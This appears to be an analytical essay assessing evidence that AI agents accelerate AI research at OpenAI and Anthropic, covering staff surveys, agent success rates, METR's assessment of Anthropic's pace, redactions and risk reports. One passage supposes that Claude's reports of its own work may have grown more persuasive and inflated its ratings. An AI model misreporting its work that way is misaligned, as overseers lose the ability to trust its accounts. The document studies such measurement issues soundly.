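A survey in the November report comes closer to measuring what agents are worth. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would give up four people, it values six people with agents as highly as ten without them, so agents make each person about 1.67 times as valuable. By the same reasoning, the second answer implies that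 having agents is worth as much as multiplying the team's computing power by about 1.43.

These multiples are far smaller than the growth in usage, but they could still be too high. They are based on a hypothetical loss, since nobody actually had to give anything up. A team that has reorganised its work around agents would also lose more by giving them up suddenly than it gained by adopting them, so that loss would overstate how much agents sped up its work.

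In a smaller OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The question resembles a threshold in the 2025 version of the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, which set the "High" level for AI self-improvement at roughly the same boost over 2024 as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, is OpenAI's first public model at that level. The survey doesn't measure how much faster anyone works, since researchers could all prefer an assistant that doubles one person's output and adds very little to another's.

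OpenAI also tracks how many experiments its researchers run, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI links this to its coding agents but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. That same month, the company restricted work on its most capable models for safety reasons. In the week after it tightened security on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The record therefore came in a month when much of the research on OpenAI's best models had slowed down, because OpenAI counts experiments on weaker models the same as those on its leading model.

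Traffic on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help has fallen. Attendance has also declined at several teams' advice sessions, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. This is modest evidence that agents now solve problems that used to take up a colleague's time.

### How often agents succeed

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify sessions in which researchers had given tasks to coding agents. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken and estimated how often the agents had succeeded. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, along with any point on its chart that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam, the November report updated the method and extended the series. It gives these rates of success without human help:

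| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed more often when a person steps in. In the six months covered by the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

The averages combine very different kinds of work:

| Task | Success without help |
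|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier".

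OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could change the average success rate even if agents stayed the same. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference coding, and agents' success rates stay at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grows from a quarter of requests to half, overall success rises from 38.5% to 52%.

A change in the mix of tasks may have raised the average success rate. Between January and August, agents' work grew especially quickly on technical help and monitoring, the two tasks with the highest success rates. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level work, which would pull the average down. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of the changing mix by running March's model on a sample of October's tasks.

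Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also cause errors. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions have an unclear outcome and agents succeed in 46% of the other 60. The true success rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all the unclear sessions failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. Failures may be harder to recognise than successes, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

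### Testing Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam estimated 80% time horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He based these on this kind of data and on a chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon. The corresponding estimates based on the ECI are about 9 hours and 6 hours. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon has grown slowly.

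One can check these claims roughly against OpenAI's headline figures. METR's success curve has two unknowns, the 50% time horizon and the steepness b, so two success rates are just enough to determine it. If the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks are 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
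| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% time horizon for October matches Naam's, partly by coincidence, since he raised his figure to allow for flaws in the data and this calculation doesn't. The 80% time horizon also grew slowly, as he describes. But the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131-day doubling time METR measured on its benchmark for models released since 2023.

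The 50% time horizon grew faster than the 80% one because the success curve became flatter. In March, doubling a task's length nearly halved the success rate, from 23% to 13%. In October, it reduced the rate by only about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. Agents made their largest proportional gains on long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon but has little effect on the 80% one.

The 80% values are much less certain because they lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range and OpenAI rounds its percentages. The 80% time horizon could have fallen by a quarter or more than doubled without changing the rounded figures. For the 50% time horizon, the rounded figures are consistent with doubling times of about four to six months. OpenAI's charts include other task lengths, so Naam had better data for the 80% level than these two groups provide.

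Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. If a fraction u of tasks are impossible for such reasons, then

observed success = (1 − u) × success on possible tasks

Dividing OpenAI's percentages by 1 − u and fitting the curve again gives the success rate on tasks that an agent could actually complete.

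| Impossible tasks | 80% time horizon, March | 80% time horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

Naam writes that the adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. He is right that a gap exists, since even 44 minutes is only a twelfth of the roughly nine hours implied by the ECI. His conclusion about growth depends more on the adjustment. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible in both months, the 80% time horizon doubled about three times as fast as the unadjusted figures suggest. An 80% threshold is especially sensitive to impossible tasks because, if they made up a fifth of the total, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of tasks in the raw data, however short the tasks were.

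Part of the gap also comes from METR's use of newcomers' times. Naam notes that an expert might work up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference in speed and a 20% share of impossible tasks would remove nearly the whole gap at OpenAI. Both values are high estimates, though, and nobody has measured either for the tasks in OpenAI's data.

Benchmark tasks are also easier than real work in ways that neither correction covers. Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences. For example, the tasks are scored automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee adds that people at work often have to decide what needs doing, and their goals may change along the way.

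Excluding impossible tasks makes sense when judging how able a model is, but the unadjusted figures may be more useful for judging how much research a company can hand over, because someone still has to deal with the vague requests and broken tools. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania cites Naam in reply to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from exponential benchmark trends. The data support caution about that inference, but they are weaker evidence that progress on real research is slow, because the 50% time horizon grew quickly.

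In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the October curve holds for longer tasks, agents would complete a three-day task (24 working hours) without help about 17% of the time. This estimate is compatible with OpenAI's announcement because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction.

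### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Infobae notes that none of the work Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

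If the February share was exactly 1%, it doubled 4.7 times in six months, or about every 39 days. At that pace, the share would pass 100% within two and a half months of the August measurement, which is impossible. The 39-day figure is also uncertain, because "under 1%" could be any share down to zero. A starting share of 0.5% would give a doubling time of 32 days, and 0.1% would give 23 days.

Extrapolating the odds keeps the projected share of work that Claude leads below 100%. The odds grew about 35-fold as the share rose from 1% to 26%, and another 35-fold increase would bring the share to 92% by February 2027. But this projection assumes that the share can approach 100% and that the remaining tasks will follow the same curve. The quarter of the work that Claude learned to lead first was probably the easiest.

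The definition can also make gradual progress look sudden. If Claude did 40% of every task in February and 60% in August, its contribution would have grown by half, but the share of tasks where it did most of the work would have jumped from zero to 100%. The definition could also hide progress if Claude contributed much more to difficult tasks but still didn't do most of the work on any of them.

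By Amdahl's law, research would run 1.35 times as fast if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work, or larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and acknowledged this. If the models overrate Claude's work by a constant amount, the level is too high but the rise is still real. If a newer model did the later ratings, or if Claude's reports of its own work became more persuasive, part of the rise could come from how the work was rated. Anthropic could test for this by asking people to rate a random sample of tasks from both months without telling them which month each task came from.

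### Who supplies the ideas

If agents rarely come up with good ideas, research could still depend on people even when agents complete most tasks. For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. According to Infobae, those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. AI models had helped implement these ideas.

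For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the same group said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

These are recollections from a small number of people, and it can be hard to tell who first had an idea in a long conversation. The shift between the two models is too small to extrapolate from. Staff said that agents still lacked research judgement and produced low-quality work that needed careful checking. One researcher claimed to be better than the models at recognising ideas worth pursuing, but had no confidence that this would last.

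AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test. A team based mainly at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down each paper's main research questions. The team then gave AI agents the questions, thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and six days to write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training.

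The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

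The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models behind OpenAI's October figures. Still, the agents failed mostly at judging which ideas to pursue and when to give up on them, and OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness.

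When the goal is easy to measure, agents do somewhat better. In METR's test on the small language model NanoGPT, six AI models tried to speed up training code that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

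METR calculated the cost of human work by assuming that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours, based on interviews with two of the most active contributors and estimates by an AI model. At that rate, the agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The human cost is very uncertain, and contributors had already made many of the easier improvements to the project. But the newer models clearly did better than the older ones, which had achieved nothing.

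### Self-reports and controlled trials

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up researchers is to ask them. Anthropic's staff have reported a 4x speed-up, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4x to 2x. But people find the speed-up hard to judge because they rarely do the same job both with and without AI.

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects software developers' speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the paper's abstract, which describes the design. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

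Developers in the trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. The programmer Simon Willison contrasts this result with their belief after the trial that AI had reduced their time by 20%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI but had actually worked about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect on their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5.

| Source | Method | Speed with AI, compared with no AI |
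|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Timed tasks, randomly assigned | 0.84x |
| Developers in the same trial | Their own estimate afterwards | 1.25x |
| METR's survey of technical workers | Self-reports | 1.4x to 2x |
| OpenAI's research staff | Headcount they would give up | about 1.67x |
| Anthropic's staff | Self-reports | 4x |

If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x speedup would actually be about 2.7x. But the correction comes from a trial of 16 developers using much weaker tools, and nobody knows whether it still applies. The trial was also an unusually hard test for AI, because the developers already knew their projects very well.

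METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and the latest tools. METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers than before had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up. For example, if half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and the other half work 1.1 times as fast, AI would reduce the total time across all developers by about 30%. If the first half refused to take part, the trial would find a reduction of only about 9%.

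METR concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. METR still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's explanation that it based this view on conversations with participants, and that the data were "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

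So the best controlled evidence describes tools from early 2025, before agents could do hours of work alone. The old study design would also suit current work badly because it timed one task at a time, whereas many of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. A person might spend longer on each task and still finish more in a week. Randomly giving whole teams different models for several weeks would measure this, but it would require many teams, and some would have to accept weaker tools.

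Faster programming also doesn't guarantee faster results. Dubach argues in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it still slow teams down. He cites DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which linked AI adoption to more frequent delivery but less stable software. OpenAI expects that in research, too, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and limit progress. METR's investigation at Anthropic therefore started with how quickly the company's models were improving, then tried to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI.

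## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster, and why

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It relied on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

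METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check part of the conclusion about speed against benchmark scores, but the conclusion about the cause depends much more on METR's judgement.

### The measured acceleration

METR measured the pace mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In a set of refitted charts, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts METR's newer trend at 29 points a year, which makes the older one about 15.

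METR gave two ranges, one for the AECI estimate and one for Anthropic's real pace of improvement. The first is a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The second is a judgement based on all the evidence METR saw. In a passage Zvi quotes, METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most of the team thought the pace had roughly doubled.

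The finding surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. But in its assessment, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR also notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects.

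### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Publishing it might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let other people argue for a different interpretation.

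Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with the task data that OpenAI has published.

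METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These problems don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they matter more than usual when readers have to trust the assessors.

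### How sensitive the 1.9x is

Anyone combining benchmarks into an index has to choose how much weight to give each gain. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on a benchmark has usually made more progress than one that improves from 50% to 55%, because the remaining questions tend to be the hardest. How much more depends on how difficulty varies among the questions. The gain near the top represents 3.7 times as much progress if the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, and 2.9 times as much if they follow a normal distribution.

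This assumption matters most for the newest models, because they score near the top of many benchmarks. When METR tried other assumptions, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1x, which is almost none, to 2.9x. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore don't establish that the pace has doubled. METR's conclusion also relies on evidence that readers can't see.

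A single large jump could also look like a faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview by Forecasting AI Futures, suggests that Anthropic may have used more compute to train this model than its earlier trend would imply. Leaked information indicated that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the jump came from the model's size, later models might return to a slower pace of improvement.

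Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether a speedup is a one-off jump or a lasting change in pace. Suppose Anthropic gained 29 points in a year, 15 from its usual pace and 14 from a one-off jump. The best forecast for the next year would then be 15 points, or growth of about 8x in the time horizon. If the faster pace were lasting, the forecast would be another 29 points, or growth of more than 50x.

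dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. The true change could therefore be a mixture of the two. METR argued against a jump alone, and the newest unreleased models support it, because they kept scoring above the old trend after Mythos.

These unreleased models are important to the result. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR added three internal models, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. But they may not be three independent pieces of evidence. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and suspects that the models in each pair share pre-training. The scores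 within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the newer pace.

Adding new models also explains why published estimates rose so quickly. The system card, a technical document that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, put the acceleration at 1.5x or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, and METR gave 1.9x in early November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Extrapolating from these rising estimates would mistake better data for a faster pace. The revisions are still evidence against a one-off jump, because after such a jump the estimate would have tended to fall as more models were added.

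Companies can also raise their scores by tuning models to particular benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures suspects that Anthropic does this more for the tests it uses internally, which would make its scores higher than Epoch AI's independent ones. Tuning creates a false acceleration only if it increases over time, because a constant amount would raise every score equally and leave the slope unchanged. If tuning added three points to the latest models' scores and nothing to those from a year earlier, the true gain would be 26 points instead of 29, and the acceleration 1.7x instead of 1.9x.

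### Why Anthropic's trend can differ from the industry's

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent progress since then isn't real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor measure of the true pace. The second explanation is the opposite of what Forecasting AI Futures suspects, though that suspicion concerned only the tests Anthropic runs itself.

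Other companies may have sped up less than Anthropic, whose rate of improvement rose 90%. OpenAI's models improved by 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index, while Epoch AI's index shows 14 points a year for the best models from any company. If a point represents the same improvement on both indexes, OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, and even that gap could come from differences between the indexes or the periods they cover.

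One company can accelerate for some time without changing the industry trend, because that trend is set by whichever model is best. Suppose the top score is 150 and rises by 14 points a year, while another company's best model scores 142 and its progress has accelerated to 29 points a year. That acceleration doesn't affect the industry trend until the company takes the lead a little over six months later, at a score of about 157.

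Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record, because the company started behind and caught up. Catching up is usually easier than leading, since a follower knows which approaches have worked and can often copy them. If this were the whole explanation, Anthropic's pace should fall back towards the industry's once it had no one left to copy. By September, its best public model was two points behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, so there had been little chance to test this prediction.

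A company that is behind has often had a slow period, which makes its later growth look faster. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But Anthropic's older trend of about 15 points a year doesn't look especially slow, since Epoch AI estimates 14 for the industry. If Anthropic's normal pace was really 20 points a year, the acceleration would be 1.45x, close to the figure for all developers.

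### Compute, reasoning and staff

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the acceleration harder to explain, because a large part of AI progress comes from compute. Suppose growth in training compute contributed half of the old 15 points a year and still contributes 7.5. To reach 29 points a year, everything else must now contribute 21.5 instead of 7.5, nearly three times as much. METR argued similarly, in the text reprinted by uncutnews.ch, that a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs, since research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on compute.

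The finding also weakens the theory that Mythos was a one-off jump in model size. It does not rule out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments, which is a separate input.

Reasoning training is another possible cause. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration across the industry to April 2024, a few months before OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so almost all of it came after that acceleration began. The move to reasoning therefore can't explain a further acceleration from October 2025 unless Anthropic benefited from it late. It may have, because it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than halfway through the comparison period.

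The gains from reasoning may also have continued as companies devoted more compute to reinforcement learning. They could have moved this compute from other kinds of training without increasing their total compute any faster. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that these gains would slow in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's pace had not slowed by October 2026, but the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

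One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Leading AI companies were already hiring quickly, which contributed to the earlier pace, so hiring could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic hired faster than before or found unusually productive people. In the growth model with p equal to 0.6, research effort 50% above its usual path would increase the pace by 28%. Doubling the pace would take 3.2 times the usual effort, which is a lot to expect from hiring alone. METR had data on headcount and on which staff had contributed to progress, so it could judge this better than outsiders can.

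According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because spending covers far more than training compute. The two explanations may also overlap. If a company pays to run thousands of AI agents that speed up its research, an economist could attribute the extra progress to spending and METR could attribute it to AI. Whether progress can sustain itself depends on how much of the extra pace would remain if spending stopped growing.

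### How much of the acceleration AI causes

METR's guess was that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall pace is g times the old one and AI causes a share s of the increase, then

pace from AI alone = 1 + s × (g − 1)

The table applies this to METR's central estimate of the AECI trend and to both ends of its wider range. A share of 50% is the lowest that fits METR's statement that AI probably caused the majority.

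| Overall pace | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

The formula assumes that the causes add together. If they multiply instead, the middle figure in the last column falls from 1.72x to 1.67x. Uncertainty about the overall pace matters far more than this choice, and also more than the difference between 50% and 80%.

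The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. METR did find a plausible mechanism in interviews. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. AI was mostly assisting people. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

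Other evidence from Anthropic is consistent with METR's estimate but can't confirm it. In informal polls on Slack in October, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the company. In July, Kwa (2026) used an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's researchers merged per day to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled their effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

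METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew during 2026. The AECI estimate gives one average pace for the whole year, so it can't show how the pace changed as AI's contribution grew. For illustration, suppose AI caused 30% of the increase at the start of the year and 80% at the end. Here are two ways to get an average of 1.9x:

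| | Pace at the start | Added by AI | Added by other causes | Pace at the end | Added by AI | Added by other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 1.9x | 0.27 | 0.63 | 1.9x | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Rising pace | 1.4x | 0.12 | 0.28 | 2.4x | 1.12 | 0.28 |

Progress may have kept a steady pace since October 2025, with AI's contribution replacing that of other causes that were fading. Alternatively, the other causes may have stayed the same while AI's growing contribution was already accelerating progress. Forecasts that extend the acceleration depend on something like the second case. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which favours the second case, but the public data are too sparse to tell which is right.

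### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Anthropic's risk reports assess, among other things, the danger from AI that automates research. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

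By August, that possibility had become the main issue. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

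The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

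The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but a factor of two matters in practice. Naam describes Anthropic as expecting soon to reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed.

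Whether a doubling has happened depends partly on what the threshold counts. METR's central estimate is about a doubling of the overall pace. If the threshold counts only the part of the increase that AI causes, and that part is 80%, the figure is 1.7x or 1.8x. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

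### Testing for a self-sustaining loop

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the growth may not sustain itself. No leading company has stopped adding people, chips or money, so the evidence has to be indirect. Four findings would together make a strong case:

| Finding | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The acceleration persists over several generations of models, measured on a fixed scale | Partly met |
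| It remains after accounting for compute and staff | Met for training compute, according to METR; not publicly shown for experiment compute or staff |
| It grows as AI does more of the work | Not publicly shown |
| It appears at more than one developer | Not met |

The acceleration has lasted about a year and continued after Mythos Preview, but the unreleased models came only weeks apart and some may share the same pre-training. Another year of data would be much more informative. If the acceleration was a one-off jump, the further gain by October 2027 should be about 15 AECI points. It should be about 29 if the change of pace is lasting, and more than 29 if the loop is getting stronger. These gains are different enough to tell apart, provided the index still measures capabilities reliably. Models already score close to the maximum on its benchmarks, so the company would need to add harder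 ones and run them on both old and new models. Otherwise, a change in the tests could be mistaken for a change in the pace of improvement.

Accounting for compute and staff requires yearly growth figures for each and an estimate of how much progress each produces. If Anthropic's experiment compute and research staff had grown no faster since October 2025 than before, they would be poor explanations for the acceleration, and AI would be a much better one. If both had grown faster, higher spending might have produced a large part of the extra progress, and the company would have to keep increasing its budget to maintain that pace.

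The timing makes the link with AI's share of the work uncertain. Anthropic's pace increased from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of its research in February 2026. Claude's leading role therefore came too late to explain the start of the acceleration, though AI may already have been helping a great deal as an assistant. The share of research Claude leads has risen steeply since, so if AI is the main cause, the AECI should have grown faster in late 2026 than in late 2025, allowing for the time needed to train new models.

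Even that pattern could have another cause, because a bigger compute budget lets a company run more agents and experiments at once. Comparing parts of the research that rely heavily on AI with parts that don't would help separate the two causes. METR's public report gives no acceleration or attribution figures for the individual stages of training.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or compute or a lack of new algorithms, that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, the absence of a bottleneck for another year would be consistent with both growth driven by rising budgets and growth that sustains itself.

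OpenAI offers the best chance of an independent test. Its researchers now use agents far more than they did in the spring, so if heavy use of AI doubles the pace of progress, OpenAI's progress should eventually speed up by a similar amount. Its rate of 16.4 points a year isn't yet clear evidence of any acceleration. The restrictions it imposed in August may have slowed its progress, and models trained with the help of so many agents may not be finished. A sustained rise well above 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index would be more convincing than either company's own figures, but it would take longer to appear because the index doesn't include models that companies haven't released.
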